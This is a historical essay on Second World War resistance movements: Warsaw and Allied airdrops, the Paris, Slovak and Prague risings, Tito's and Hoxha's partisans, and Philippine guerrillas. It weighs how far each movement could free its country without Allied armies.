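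The Americans wanted to send bombers from Britain with fighter escorts, but the fighters could make the trip only by landing at the Soviet bases near Poltava, in Ukraine, that American aircraft already used. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, asked for permission on 14 August. The Soviet reply, which he quoted in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*, called the rising "a purely adventuristic affair". Andrey Vyshinsky, Molotov's deputy, told him that even letting the planes land would make the Soviet Union a participant.

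Two days later Harriman asked Molotov what had changed since Stalin's promise. According to the Soviet record, Molotov's *Meeting with the US Ambassador Harriman and the British Ambassador Kerr* (1944), he replied that new information had shown the rising to be the work of "adventurists from London" who were slandering the Soviet Union in the press and on the radio. The record contains no military explanation for the change. Molotov also argued that a few hundred guns would not help the people of Warsaw and would only increase their losses, and he warned Harriman that the Soviet command might soon want the Poltava airfields back.

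Molotov was probably right that airdrops alone could not have saved the rising. But that was at most a reason not to send Soviet planes, and it did not explain why the Soviets would not let damaged British aircraft land behind their lines.

Churchill wanted to send the planes anyway. His draft message to Stalin of 25 August, included in *Allied support for Warsaw*, said that the flights would go ahead unless Stalin directly forbade them. Roosevelt refused to sign it because he did not think it would help "the long range general war prospect". Churchill also considered stopping supply convoys to the Soviet Union, but the Foreign Office talked him out of it. Britain and the United States still needed the Red Army to defeat Germany, so there were few threats they could safely make.

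Stalin gave way on 9 September. Nine days later 107 American bombers dropped about 1,300 containers from high altitude, but by then the Poles held so little of the city that they recovered only 300 to 400. Soviet biplanes had begun their own flights on 13 September. In about two weeks they dropped 131 tons of food and 1,478 submachine guns, roughly five times as many as the Home Army had possessed on 1 August. Many loads fell without parachutes and broke. Even so, the figures suggest how much a nearby air force could have delivered in August, when the Poles held far more ground.

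### Why the Red Army stopped at the Vistula

Soviet accounts blamed exhaustion and a German counter-attack for the Red Army's halt outside Warsaw, whereas many Polish and Western historians think that Stalin let the Germans destroy the Home Army for him. The evidence for the first days of August favours the Soviet account. Stalin told Mikołajczyk that he had expected to enter Warsaw on 6 August, but that the Germans had brought up four tank divisions and another division from Italy. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Germans had in fact attacked, badly damaging the Soviet 2nd Tank Army near Wołomin and driving it back about ten kilometres. The National WWII Museum's *The Allied Responses to the Warsaw Uprising of 1944* reports general agreement that Soviet forces could not have launched an all-out attack on Warsaw on 1 August. Even Tebinka, who is sure that Stalin wanted the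 rising to fail, accepts that the counter-attack stopped the Red Army for a time.

Purely military explanations for the Soviet halt become less convincing as August goes on. The best German tank units moved away to attack Soviet bridgeheads further south, leaving a weak infantry division in front of Praga. On 16 August the war diary of the German 9th Army recorded surprise that Soviet attacks had stopped along its whole front. On 8 August Marshals Georgy Zhukov and Konstantin Rokossovsky had sent Stalin a plan for an offensive towards Warsaw that could begin on the 25th, but he did not order it. He had military reasons, since the Red Army was about to attack in Romania, where it made enormous gains. David Glantz, an American historian of the Red Army, argues that it could not have given the rising effective help in August or early September, whatever Stalin wanted.

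Two other decisions are much harder to explain in military terms. Stalin refused to let Allied planes supplying Warsaw land at Soviet airfields, and on 23 August Soviet troops received orders to disarm any Home Army units trying to reach the city. Neither decision saved the Red Army any effort, and the second used soldiers to stop help from reaching the rising.

By mid-September the Red Army was across the Vistula from the fighting in Warsaw. It took Praga in four days, but by then the Germans had blown up the bridges. From 15 September, units of the First Polish Army, which the Soviet Union had raised and still controlled, crossed the river in boats. The force was too small and had poor artillery support. Tebinka puts its dead and missing at about 2,000. The Soviet command did not send its own infantry after them. On 23 September Molotov told a representative of the Polish communists that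 the Soviet view of the rising had not changed.

*Warsaw uprising begins* suggests that Stalin mainly wanted to show the Western Allies that he was offering help. The timing fits, since the flights and landings came just after the British cabinet had protested to him. A serious crossing might still have failed, because the Poles held only a narrow strip of the west bank by then and several German tank divisions were still in the area. Zhukov later said that he and Rokossovsky had advised against an offensive because of Soviet losses. Stalin probably could not have taken Warsaw in the first week of August. But his later refusal to let the Allies use Soviet airfields was a political choice, and in September he could have done much more than he did.

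### Whether the Home Army should have risen

Poles argued about the rising before it began. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, the commander-in-chief in exile, opposed it, but the government approved the plan on 25 July without his knowledge. On 29 July Jan Nowak-Jeziorański, a courier from London, told the Home Army's leaders that they could expect little Western help. General Władysław Anders, who commanded Polish troops in Italy, thought the rising was a disaster with no chance of success.

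Ciechanowski criticised the basis of the plan. The Home Army was fighting the Germans while opposing the Soviet Union politically, but it could win only if Soviet soldiers arrived within days. In effect, it was relying on Stalin to rescue the people most likely to resist the government he intended to install. After Wilno, its leaders had good reason to doubt that he would.

Defenders of the decision reply that waiting was dangerous too. The Germans had declared Warsaw a fortress and might have deported its men or fought over it street by street. Thousands of young people had trained for years and could hear Soviet guns, so some might have started shooting without orders. The Soviet police would probably have arrested the Home Army's leaders in any case, as they had at Wilno, and could then have claimed that the underground had never fought. Archibald Clark Kerr, the British ambassador, also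 defended the Poles to Molotov, asking whether, after five years of German rule, anyone could really reproach them for acting too soon.

These are serious reasons for wanting to rise, but they do not justify starting because of an unconfirmed report about a few tanks. If the commanders had waited two or three more days, they would probably have learned that the Germans were pushing the Soviet spearhead back. Stalin might still have abandoned them later, but they would not have attacked when the Red Army was least able to reach them. The civilians of Warsaw had no say in the decision and made up about nine in ten of the Polish dead.

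### Why Eisenhower went into Paris

The Paris rising began while Warsaw was still fighting. On 19 August 1944 striking police seized the police headquarters, and resisters then took other public buildings. The insurgents had very little ammunition and faced about 20,000 Germans under General Dietrich von Choltitz. A truce arranged by the Swedish consul on 20 August therefore helped them, although many fighters ignored it.

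Eisenhower had intended to pass north and south of Paris and cut off its garrison, because street fighting could wreck the city and he would have to feed its people once he held it. His planners expected feeding them to take about 4,000 tons of supplies a day, and his armies were already running short of fuel.

Eisenhower changed his mind on 22 August. A resistance officer, Roger Gallois, had crossed the lines and told American commanders that the insurgents held much of Paris but could not survive long after the truce ended. The Americans also had reports that Choltitz would not fight hard against regular troops, which made the city look easier to take than Eisenhower had feared. De Gaulle was also pressing him, warning of disorder in Paris, where he feared that communists might take control. He let Eisenhower know that he might send General Philippe Leclerc's French armoured division on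 his own authority. Leclerc had already sent a small column towards the city without permission.

Leclerc's first tanks reached the city hall late on 24 August, and Choltitz surrendered the next day. About 1,500 French fighters and civilians had died. De Gaulle had a French division within about 200 kilometres of Paris. The Polish government also had experienced troops, but they were in Normandy, Italy and Britain, and the Polish soldiers on the Vistula took orders from the Soviet command.

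### Six risings compared

Durations in the table include both the first and last day of each rising. Distances are approximate and run from the relieving army's position at the start to the city or, in Slovakia, to the rising's headquarters at Banská Bystrica.

| Rising | Days held | Distance of the relieving army | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples, 27–30 September 1943 | 4 | British and Americans, 40 km | Germans left; Allied troops arrived on 1 October |
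| Warsaw, 1 August–2 October 1944 | 63 | Red Army, 15 km | Home Army surrendered; Germans destroyed the city |
| Paris, 19–25 August 1944 | 7 | Americans, 50 km; Leclerc's division, 200 km | Garrison surrendered to Leclerc |
| Slovakia, 29 August–27 October 1944 | 60 | Red Army, 200 km | Germans took Banská Bystrica; survivors fled to the mountains |
| Northern Italy (Milan), 25–29 April 1945 | 5 | Americans, 150 km | Partisans held the city when the Americans arrived |
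| Prague, 5–9 May 1945 | 5 | Americans, 85 km; Red Army, 150 km | Germans agreed to leave on 8 May; Red Army arrived the next day |

The distance to the approaching army explains very little about which risings succeeded, since the closest army was the one outside Warsaw, where the rising failed. In the four successful cases, the Germans were already leaving, cut off or about to surrender, so their commanders had more to gain from a safe way out than from recapturing streets. In Naples, where people rose against round-ups for forced labour, the German commander released hostages in return for a safe exit. In Genoa, a general surrendered with several thousand men to a partisan committee before the Americans arrived. The Germans at Warsaw, by contrast, meant to hold the Vistula and needed the roads through the city.

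The Slovak rising depended on the same outside power as Warsaw's, in the same weeks. Much of the Slovak army turned against its pro-German government. Two Slovak divisions in the east were supposed to open the Carpathian passes to the Red Army, but partisan attacks brought German troops into the country before the plotters were ready, and the Germans disarmed both divisions within days. The Czechoslovak government-in-exile had signed a treaty with Stalin in 1943, and its better relations with him brought the Slovaks far more help than Warsaw received. Soviet aircraft flew in weapons and a Czechoslovak airborne brigade, and the Red Army attacked in the mountains on 8 September. It expected to break through in about five days but took a month to capture the Dukla pass, with tens of thousands of casualties, and the rising was defeated.

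The Prague rising began three days before Germany's surrender took effect. American troops reached Plzeň, about 85 kilometres away, on 6 May and could probably have driven on against little opposition. Eisenhower had offered to advance further, but he agreed to hold his position when the Soviet high command asked him to. The insurgents' most effective help came from a division of Russians who had been serving Germany and changed sides for two days. About 1,700 Czech fighters died in the rising.

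## Yugoslavia and Albania, the closest cases to self-liberation

The cities that rose up in 1944 held out for weeks at most, but communist-led partisans in the mountains of Yugoslavia and Albania fought for years and finished the war as national armies. No British or American army advanced through either country, and the Red Army entered only the north and east of Yugoslavia. Of the occupied countries, these two come closest to having removed the Germans mainly by their own efforts.

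### Why partisan armies grew in Yugoslavia

Germany conquered Yugoslavia in eleven days in April 1941 and began withdrawing its best divisions almost at once for the attack on the Soviet Union. About 300,000 Yugoslav soldiers ignored the surrender and avoided capture. The Axis states divided the country among themselves and put the Ustasha in charge of a dependent Croatian state that included Bosnia.

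In *Partisans and Chetniks in occupied Yugoslavia by Heather Williams*, a critique of a handbook chapter, Trifković (2020) puts the German army in Serbia and the Croatian state that summer at only about 30,000 men. They could barely hold the main towns and industrial sites. For a time in the first weeks of the revolt, their commanders forbade them to hunt guerrillas, fearing that even a tiny defeat would make good propaganda for the rebels. Most of the soldiers were older men, and their divisions had two infantry regiments instead of the usual three. The terrain also favoured the rebels, since a few riflemen above a mountain road could stop a column and leave before help came.

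Terror brought in recruits too, especially Serbs fleeing the Ustasha's massacres. Greece also had mountains and a hated occupier, but its guerrillas did little in 1941. Yugoslavia's Communist Party was ready sooner because its members had learned to run secret cells during the two decades it was banned. It also recruited from every nationality, whereas the Chetniks were nearly all Serbs and killed many Muslims and Croats.

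The two movements were also organised differently. Most Chetniks lived at home and assembled when their commander called them, so he had to consider what the Germans would do to their villages. From December 1941 Tito formed mobile brigades that could march to any part of the country. They could attack in one district and move on, leaving the residents to face any reprisals.

### The long retreat and the escapes of 1943

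After the defeat in Serbia, Tito moved to eastern Bosnia and hoped to return. Trifković thinks Soviet defeats in May 1942 helped change Tito's mind, because they showed that the Red Army would not arrive soon. That summer his brigades marched about 300 kilometres north-west. In November, eight of them took Bihać from a garrison of 4,300, mostly Croatian troops. The Partisans soon controlled around 25,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Sicily.

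The Germans attacked this territory in January 1943, partly to protect their supply of bauxite, the ore for aluminium. They reported more than 8,500 Partisan casualties and 335 German dead in the first month. Tito retreated south-east with about 4,000 sick and wounded until he reached the river Neretva, where Chetniks working with the Italians held the far bank. His engineers had blown up the bridge at Jablanica, so they laid planks across the wreckage. The Partisans crossed on foot at night and broke through the Chetniks.

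During this battle Tito's envoys also negotiated with the Germans. They discussed exchanging prisoners, and Tito wanted a truce. Some accounts say he got one, but Trifković finds no evidence of this and attributes the German halt on the Neretva to quarrels with the Italians and the need to rest the troops.

The second escape was closer. In May the Germans began an operation in Montenegro and Herzegovina, initially aimed at the Chetniks, and captured one of their commanders with 4,000 men. They then surrounded Tito's main force, about 20,000 people, in the gorges around the Sutjeska river. A bomb wounded Tito. The survivors broke out in June, but roughly a third of the force had died, including many of the wounded it had to leave behind.

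German encirclements repeatedly failed because the troops had to cover too much ground, Italian units often arrived late or let the Partisans through, and divisions needed elsewhere left as soon as an operation ended. Partisans then returned to the district. But escaping did not drive the Germans out, and in the first half of 1943 Tito's main force could not hold any large area against a serious attack.

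### Weapons and territory from the Italian surrender

Italy's surrender in September 1943 rescued the Partisans from this position. About 380,000 Italian soldiers were in Yugoslavia, Albania and Greece, and the Germans and the guerrillas raced to disarm them. At Split, on the Dalmatian coast, the Partisans seized enormous stocks of food, fuel, clothing and ammunition, and carried much of this into the hills before the Germans recaptured the port. Several thousand Italians joined the Partisans.

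The Germans soon controlled most of the ports but not the country behind them. The Partisans held some of the islands, so boats could bring supplies from southern Italy, which the Allies had just taken. Until the following spring, though, the Partisans armed themselves mainly with weapons taken from the occupiers.

German intelligence estimated that Tito had 50,000 to 60,000 fighters in June 1943 and 90,000 by the end of September. Yugoslav accounts give a figure of about 300,000 for the end of the year. The Germans still counted only 120,000 in August 1944, so either they missed many part-time fighters or the Yugoslav figure was much too high. The total then rose to about 650,000 by the end of 1944 and 800,000 by April 1945. Much of this increase came from conscription in Serbia and Macedonia after the Germans had left.

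### Britain changes sides

Britain had first backed Mihailović, whom the Yugoslav government-in-exile made its minister of war. In 1943 Britain learned from decrypted German signals and from its officers with the Partisans that Tito's men were doing most of the fighting, while many of Mihailović's Chetnik commanders were working with the Italians. Churchill cared most about which side was killing Germans, and at Tehran in November and December 1943 he, Roosevelt and Stalin agreed to support the Partisans. The British asked Mihailović to destroy two railway bridges as a last test, and withdrew their officers from his forces when he did not.

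Critics later argued that London had been misled. Some blamed James Klugmann, a communist on SOE's staff in Cairo, for playing down Chetnik successes and exaggerating those of the Partisans. He had the opportunity and the motive, but he did not edit the decrypts, which gave a similar picture of the two movements.

Heather Williams makes a different objection in the chapter that Trifković criticises, writing that once the Partisans had Allied recognition they concentrated only on the civil war. Trifković replies that about 105,000 of the 183,000 Partisan deaths in a Yugoslav survey occurred between January 1944 and May 1945, and argues that only the German army could have inflicted losses on that scale. The figures are strong evidence against Williams's claim for the period as a whole, but weaker for the first nine months of 1944, because they do not separate those months from the much heavier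 front-line fighting that followed. The Partisans were certainly fighting the Chetniks for Serbia that summer, sometimes with British weapons.

Mihailović collaborated with the Germans partly because he was isolated. He ordered attacks on them in Serbia and nearby areas after Italy surrendered, but the offensive failed. As British help was ending, his commanders signed agreements with the Germans in November and December 1943 and received ammunition to fight the Partisans. Large Chetnik contingents, sometimes more than 10,000 men, then took part in the main German operations in Serbia. But according to Trifković, Mihailović had already asked the Germans for a ceasefire and weapons in November 1941, well before he lost British support.

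The British decision helped a Partisan movement that had already survived the battles of the Neretva and the Sutjeska, before the Tehran Conference, with very little British aid. German paratroops raided Tito's headquarters at Drvar in May 1944, but he escaped and set up a new headquarters on the island of Vis, protected by British ships and aircraft.

### How many German divisions the Partisans tied down

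The table counts German divisions only. A division in this theatre could have far fewer men and vehicles than one at the main fronts.

| Date | German divisions | Area | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1941 | 4 | Serbia and the Croatian state | Understrength, mostly older men |
| December 1941 | 6 | Serbia and the Croatian state | Two full-strength divisions added; both left by the end of January |
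| End of 1942 | 5 | Yugoslavia except Slovenia | Mostly the original weak divisions |
| June 1943 | 12 | All the occupied Balkans, including Greece | Mixed; included good mountain and tank divisions |
| Early 1944 | 14 | Yugoslavia and Albania | Mixed; included three divisions recruited largely from Croats and one of Cossacks |

Italy had far larger forces in the region until September 1943, and Bulgarian divisions garrisoned much of southern Serbia and Macedonia. The common claim that partisans tied down more than half a million Germans uses the total for the whole Balkans. That total was about 700,000 at the end of 1943, and it included troops in Greece and many labour and administrative units.

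Many of these troops had other duties. Hitler expected an Allied landing in the Balkans, and his directive of July 1943 made coastal defence the commander's main task. The Germans also had to guard the mines and the railway to Greece. The Balkans supplied half of Germany's oil, all its chrome and about 60 per cent of its bauxite.

Even without the Partisans, Germany might have kept its original four divisions inland and sent three more to replace the Italians on the coast, about half of the fourteen divisions it had there in early 1944. This is only a guess, but it is a better starting point than crediting the Partisans with tying down all fourteen. The Partisans did divert some excellent troops, such as the 1st Mountain Division, which came from the Russian front in the spring of 1943, but many of the other divisions would have been of limited use against the Red Army.

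### The collapse of the German position in the Balkans

On 20 August 1944 the Red Army attacked in Romania, which changed sides within days. Bulgaria followed in early September and declared war on Germany. The only good railway home for the German army group in Greece, about 300,000 men, now ran beside a hostile country. The army group had already started to pull out of southern Greece, and in October it received orders to abandon the rest.

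The Partisans were well placed to exploit this. Their divisions had been entering Serbia from Bosnia and Montenegro since the spring, and had beaten the Chetniks in most places where they met. Germany had only about 10,000 soldiers of its own in Serbia in June. Trifković reports that the Partisans had the equivalent of sixteen divisions in Serbia by the time Soviet troops crossed the border in late September.

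From 1 September, Partisans and Allied aircraft attacked railways and bridges throughout Yugoslavia. The attacks considerably hindered German reinforcements. The 117th Division left Athens for Belgrade on 44 trains from 19 September, but only 17 had arrived by 8 October. Another division never got past Macedonia.

Soviet headquarters at first forbade its troops to enter Yugoslavia. In September, Tito flew secretly from Vis to see Stalin, and they agreed on a joint attack. Trifković argues that the Red Army could have advanced directly into Hungary without crossing the Danube, and that it came to Serbia on Yugoslav initiative. Even if it had bypassed Serbia, the Germans could not have stayed there for long, because Soviet armies in Hungary would have cut the railways to the north.

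### Belgrade, October 1944

The Soviet 57th Army attacked from the Bulgarian and Romanian borders on 27 and 28 September. For more than a week the Germans held the mountain roads of eastern Serbia. Then a Soviet motorised brigade drove 120 kilometres in a day through a gap in the German line and reached the Morava valley. Other Soviet troops captured the only bridge there that could carry heavy vehicles before the Germans could blow it up.

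A Soviet mechanised corps with 160 tanks and more than 360 guns and mortars crossed the bridge and met the Partisans south of Belgrade on 12 October. The Partisans had plenty of infantry but few heavy weapons, and some of them rode into battle on the Soviet tanks. The two forces entered the city on 14 October. They had to divert troops to destroy thousands of Germans trapped to the south-east, and did not clear Belgrade until 20 October.

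The Partisans lost 2,953 dead in Belgrade, and the Soviets lost 4,350 dead and missing in the whole offensive. To the south, Bulgarian armies and Partisans took Niš and blocked the main route north from Greece. More than 3,000 Bulgarians died in that fighting.

In an archival study of the takeover of Serbia in 1944, Dević credits the Partisans with defeating the Chetniks and says the Red Army played a key part in expelling the Germans. This is a fair division of credit. Trifković's *Damned Good Amateurs* (2016) objects to writers who, since the end of communist rule, have played down or denied the Partisans' role. The Partisans did much to isolate Belgrade, but nothing they had done before suggests they could have broken its defences without Soviet tanks and artillery.

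### The front in Syrmia

After Belgrade's liberation, most Soviet troops moved on to Hungary. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, a website, Soviet headquarters told its forces not to advance deep into Yugoslavia and left the rest to Tito for political reasons. But Trifković notes that a Soviet corps was still fighting beside the Partisans in December, when they broke through German defences east of Vukovar.

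In Syrmia, the flat country between the Danube and the Sava, the Germans dug in to cover their army group's retreat from Greece and the southern flank of their forces in Hungary. Tito's army had to attack trenches, minefields and artillery across open fields. Many of its soldiers were conscripts from Serbia with a few weeks' training, and commanders who had learned to ambush columns had little experience of such battles.

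The front moved back and forth over the winter until the Yugoslavs broke through on 12 April 1945. The usual estimate is that they had lost at least 13,000 dead. By then they had Soviet guns and tanks, and the Germans had begun to withdraw.

Further south, the Partisans harassed the German army group withdrawing from Greece but failed to trap it. The Soviet and Bulgarian advance had closed the Morava valley, so the Germans took the poor roads through Kosovo, Montenegro and Bosnia. They lost many men and vehicles, but most of the force got through.

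### Which forces freed which regions

| Region | Main forces | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Serbia and Belgrade | Red Army and Partisans | September–October 1944 |
| Plains north of the Danube | Mainly the Red Army | October 1944 |
| Southern Serbia, Kosovo and Macedonia | Bulgarians and Partisans, against a withdrawing army | October–November 1944 |
| Dalmatia | Partisans, with British naval and air support | October–December 1944 |
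| Montenegro | Partisans, as the Germans withdrew | By January 1945 |
| Sarajevo and most of Bosnia | Partisans, as the Germans withdrew | By April 1945 |
| Most of Croatia and Slovenia | Partisans | April–May 1945 |
| North-eastern corner of Slovenia | Mainly the Red Army | April 1945 |

The Partisans freed more of Yugoslavia's territory than anyone else, but the Germans often gave up ground because of fighting elsewhere. In October 1944 they abandoned most of the Adriatic coast to send two divisions to threatened sectors. The Partisans still had to fight hard in Dalmatia, where they destroyed most of one of those divisions around Knin before it could get away. They did not reach Zagreb until 8 May 1945, the day Germany's surrender took effect.

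### Albania without an Allied army

The Soviets launched no offensive in Albania. Communists under Enver Hoxha led the largest resistance movement, and they too gained weapons and men when Italy surrendered. An Italian division and its commander joined the Albanian guerrillas. Hoxha's forces also fought nationalist rivals, some of whom made agreements with the Germans.

In June 1944 the Germans surrounded an estimated 9,000 communist partisans in southern Albania. Each German soldier initially had to cover more than 100 yards of front, so some groups escaped. The Germans reported killing or capturing over 2,500 partisans and losing 120 dead. Hoxha's movement recovered within weeks and advanced into the north, much as Tito's had after the Sutjeska.

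British officers arranged airdrops, and in October British commandos helped capture the southern port of Sarandë. The commandos were far too few to decide the campaign, and they soon left. At the end of October the partisans attacked Tirana, where German troops were holding the roads open for units coming from the south. The partisans fought street to street for nearly three weeks, with some help from Allied aircraft, and stopped a German column trying to reach the city. The last Germans left Tirana on 17 November. Partisans followed them north to Shkodër, which the Germans abandoned on 29 November, and two Albanian divisions continued the pursuit into Yugoslavia.

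The partisans therefore did nearly all the ground fighting, but they did not cause the German withdrawal. Germany had occupied Albania to stop an Allied landing on its coast and to protect the German position in Greece. Once Germany gave up Greece, its troops in Albania had little left to protect and might soon have been cut off. The Germans lost men and equipment in the battle for Tirana, and Hoxha's forces took the capital, but the Germans would probably have left within a few weeks anyway.

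### Could they have expelled an occupier who was winning?

The first argument for crediting the Partisans is that Germany and its allies repeatedly attacked Tito's main force with tanks and aircraft and never destroyed it. By the summer of 1944 the Germans had lost most of the mountains and could not reliably protect their own supply lines. In September Field Marshal Maximilian von Weichs, the German commander in the Balkans, decided that his staff should treat the Partisans as a regular enemy army. Guerrillas can also win without taking every city, if they make an occupier lose more than it gains by staying.

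Italy's experience partly supports this argument. In July 1941 a rising in Montenegro overran most of the Italian garrisons outside the main towns. The Italians needed almost a year to restore control, and managed it only by leaving much of the countryside to the Chetniks. In 1942 they withdrew from parts of the Croatian interior, well before Italy itself faced invasion. Without German help, Italy might eventually have decided to keep only the ports.

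Germany was a much stronger occupier and had more reason to stay, because it needed the region's metals. Two extra divisions helped it break the revolt in Serbia in 1941. In 1943 it nearly destroyed Tito's main force, even though Stalingrad and Kursk were taking most of its strength. If Germany had beaten the Soviet Union, it could have sent twenty or thirty good divisions, kept them in the districts they cleared, and starved or deported the people who fed the partisans. Its conduct in Belarus suggests that it would have been willing to do so.

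The partisans would also have found fewer recruits. Trifković observes that most people in Yugoslavia sided with whoever looked strongest at the time, and from 1943 that was Germany less and less often. The Italian surrender, which greatly helped both movements, came after Allied armies had conquered Sicily and landed in southern Italy.

The fighting in Syrmia is the best evidence of how the resistance armies would have fared in a direct contest with the Germans. A Yugoslav army of hundreds of thousands, with Soviet weapons, took nearly six months to break one short front there, even though the Germans were retreating almost everywhere else. Against an undefeated Germany, Tito's and Hoxha's forces might have survived in the mountains for years, but they would very probably not have taken Belgrade or Tirana.

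## Guerrillas in Japanese-occupied Asia

Guerrillas in Japanese-occupied Asia rarely had two advantages that Yugoslavia's partisans had. Yugoslavia had been independent before the war, and from late 1943 Allied aircraft could reach the partisans from Italy in a night. Outside China, Japan had mostly displaced colonial rulers, so some nationalists in Burma and Indonesia at first worked with the Japanese in the hope of independence. Japan had less to offer in the Philippines because the United States had already promised that the country would become independent in 1946. But the Philippines were far from any Allied base, and until late 1944 most supplies for the guerrillas came by submarine from Australia, a voyage that could take more than two weeks.

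### Soldiers, vigilantes and rival chiefs in the Philippines

The main American and Filipino forces surrendered in April and May 1942, but some soldiers hid in the hills instead. According to *Guerillas in the Philippines*, Russell Volckmann, an American officer on the main island of Luzon, later recalled seeing some of them give up and wait to die, a few turn to theft and murder, and others grow more determined with each difficulty.

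*Guerrilla Activities in the Philippines*, a history by the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander in the south-west Pacific, traces many other guerrilla bands to local defence against bandits. The Japanese garrisoned only the main towns in an archipelago of some 7,000 islands, and the national police had stopped working after the invasion, so farmers formed vigilante groups against robbers. They later joined the soldiers in the hills.

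The bands often fought one another. A dozen leaders competed for control of Leyte until the spring of 1943. On Cebu, Harry Fenton, one of the two American-born commanders, began terrorising people on his own side, and guerrilla officers tried and executed him in September 1943.

MacArthur's headquarters tried to end these quarrels by appointing commanders. In February 1943 it revived the pre-war military districts and gave Mindanao to Wendell Fertig, an American mining engineer, and Panay to Macario Peralta, a Filipino officer. An appointed commander could expect radios and ammunition, which helped him win over his rivals. The system depended on finding someone the others would follow. Samar had no such leader, and its bands had no common command until the month the Americans landed.

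### Submarines and shipping reports

Guillermo Nakar, a Filipino officer, sent radio reports from Luzon until August 1942. The Japanese captured and executed him. Peralta re-established contact from Panay that November. On 27 December Jesús Villamor, a Filipino pilot, left Australia with five others in the submarine *Gudgeon*, and a month later he was transmitting from Negros.

Charles Parsons, an American naval officer who knew the Philippines well, organised many of the later deliveries of supplies to guerrillas there. The navy eventually assigned four submarines solely to this work. The commonly cited total for the war is about 1,325 tons, delivered in 41 missions. That is almost the same tonnage as the Allies dropped in Albania and about an eighth of what they sent to France.

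MacArthur told the guerrillas to concentrate on intelligence and avoid open fighting, because the Japanese would take revenge on villagers. Coast watchers radioed the position and course of passing ships so that American submarines could attack them. Fertig's command eventually had about seventy transmitters.

MacArthur said the coastwatchers' reports had helped to sink an enormous tonnage of shipping. They probably did help, but American code-breakers were also reading messages that gave the positions of Japanese convoys, so nobody can say how many ships would have escaped without the reports.

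The guerrillas' most valuable find came from an aircraft crash off Cebu in the spring of 1944. Villagers recovered papers containing the Japanese navy's defensive plan, and the US Navy had a translation before the battle of the Philippine Sea in June. Guerrillas also captured Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, chief of staff to the commander-in-chief of the Japanese fleet, though MacArthur later announced that they had captured the commander-in-chief himself. James Cushing, the guerrilla commander on Cebu, handed Fukudome back after Japanese troops searching for him began killing civilians.

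### How firmly the guerrillas held the countryside

By 1944 the guerrillas and their civilian allies governed much of Panay, where they collected taxes, and Mindanao, where they ran a postal service. The common claim that the Japanese controlled only 12 of the 48 Philippine provinces is plausible if control means having troops in most towns. But many guerrilla districts were free mainly because the Japanese had not tried to hold them. When the Japanese landed in force on Bohol in June 1944, the island's guerrilla organisation collapsed, and it recovered only after some of the troops left in July.

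On Luzon, which had a much larger garrison, the Japanese killed or captured one guerrilla leader after another in 1942 and 1943. Volckmann took over the main force in the north in early 1944 but had no radio contact with Australia until September.

The table gives wartime strengths for five of the larger commands. All the figures date from the autumn of 1944 or later, when an American victory was already likely.

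| Area | Commander | Fighters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindanao | Wendell Fertig | 38,000 | January 1945 |
| Panay | Macario Peralta | 22,500, about half of them armed | March 1945 |
| Negros | Salvador Abcede | 13,000 | December 1944 |
| Northern Luzon | Russell Volckmann | 8,000, of whom 2,000 were well armed | 9 January 1945 |
| Leyte | Ruperto Kangleon | 3,200 | Autumn 1944 |

### The Hukbalahap

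The Hukbalahap (short for "People's Army Against the Japanese" in Tagalog) began in March 1942 on the rice plains north of Manila. Luis Taruc commanded it. Communists led the movement, but most of its fighters were tenant farmers, many from unions that had fought landlords over crop shares in the 1930s. Estimates of its armed strength usually range from 10,000 to 20,000 fighters.

Members of the Hukbalahap, known as Huks, ambushed Japanese patrols and Filipino police who worked with the Japanese. They also hid rice from the occupiers, which helped both the resistance and the farmers. A Japanese attack in March 1943 scattered the Huks' main units, but they recovered because they could return to villages where they had families and supporters.

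The Huks received almost nothing from Australia. They used rifles left behind after the fighting of 1942 and others taken from the police. They also fought guerrillas led by American officers, and each side accused the other of attacking it or abusing villagers. The movement shows that a guerrilla army could grow large without outside weapons, even on a plain close to the capital. In January 1945 the Huks took over several towns in central Luzon, but by then the Americans had landed and the Japanese were withdrawing to the mountains.

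### From Leyte to Bessang Pass

The Americans landed on Leyte on 20 October 1944. Kangleon's men blew up bridges to slow Japanese reinforcements, reported troop movements and kept the roads clear. On other islands the guerrillas had often cleared the landing places before the Americans arrived. On Panay they held nine airstrips and were lined up to meet the first American troops. On Mindanao, Fertig's men captured Malabang and its airfield, so the Americans landed further down the coast. These successes saved the Americans time and lives, but the guerrillas won them against isolated garrisons that Japan could no longer reinforce.

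*Northern Luzon*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, finds that American headquarters expected little more from the guerrillas than raids, sabotage and intelligence. But Volckmann's force blocked the mountain roads so effectively that the Japanese commander, General Tomoyuki Yamashita, moved most of his 19th Division north, partly to reopen them. The guerrillas also cleared much of the west coast, and the Americans dropped a plan to send a regular division there.

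With American weapons and new recruits, the force grew from 8,000 to 18,000 within two months of the landing on 9 January. According to an account in Small Wars Journal, it had passed 22,000 within days of being ordered to mobilise. That figure includes the "Bolo Battalions", reserves named after a long knife, so it is a poor guide to how many men had rifles.

Another chapter of the official history, *Action at the Northern Apex*, describes what happened when these guerrillas attacked prepared defences. On 29 March one regiment of fewer than 3,000 men, with a few captured guns and some American air support, began advancing towards Bessang Pass, on a steep mountain road. By mid-May it had gained several ridges, but a Japanese counter-attack on 17 May retook almost all of them and scattered one of the regiment's battalions for days.

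Volckmann then brought up two more regiments, and the Americans added a battalion of artillery, whose shells landed as close as 50 yards in front of the attackers. The guerrillas took the pass on 14 June. The Japanese defenders were starving, sick and nearly out of ammunition, yet about 120 people on Volckmann's side died in the final two weeks. Like the Yugoslavs in Syrmia, the guerrillas needed an ally's heavy weapons to break a fixed front.

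The guerrillas also overestimated the damage they did. Volckmann's force claimed 19,700 Japanese dead between January and mid-June, including those killed by units under American command near Baguio. The official history, which compared Japanese and American records, attributes nearly 10,000 deaths in north-western Luzon directly or indirectly to the force. The guerrillas claimed 2,600 dead for the last two weeks at Bessang Pass, although the Japanese had at most 2,250 men there and some escaped.

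### Why the recognised list is so long

After the war the United States had to decide who had been a guerrilla. Recognition gave a person the standing of a soldier in the Philippine Army, with pay and veterans' benefits. According to Klein, the final list named 260,715 guerrillas. But *Overview of the Philippine Commonwealth Army and Guerilla review process* explains that the total of just over 260,000 also includes members of the Philippine Commonwealth Army.

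According to a U.S. Army report on the recognition programme, about 1.3 million requests arrived, nearly a million of them from Luzon. The Luzon requests equalled about one in nine of the island's population, including children. Some applicants forged papers to show that they had served with American units, and some leaders took money from people who feared being left off the rosters.

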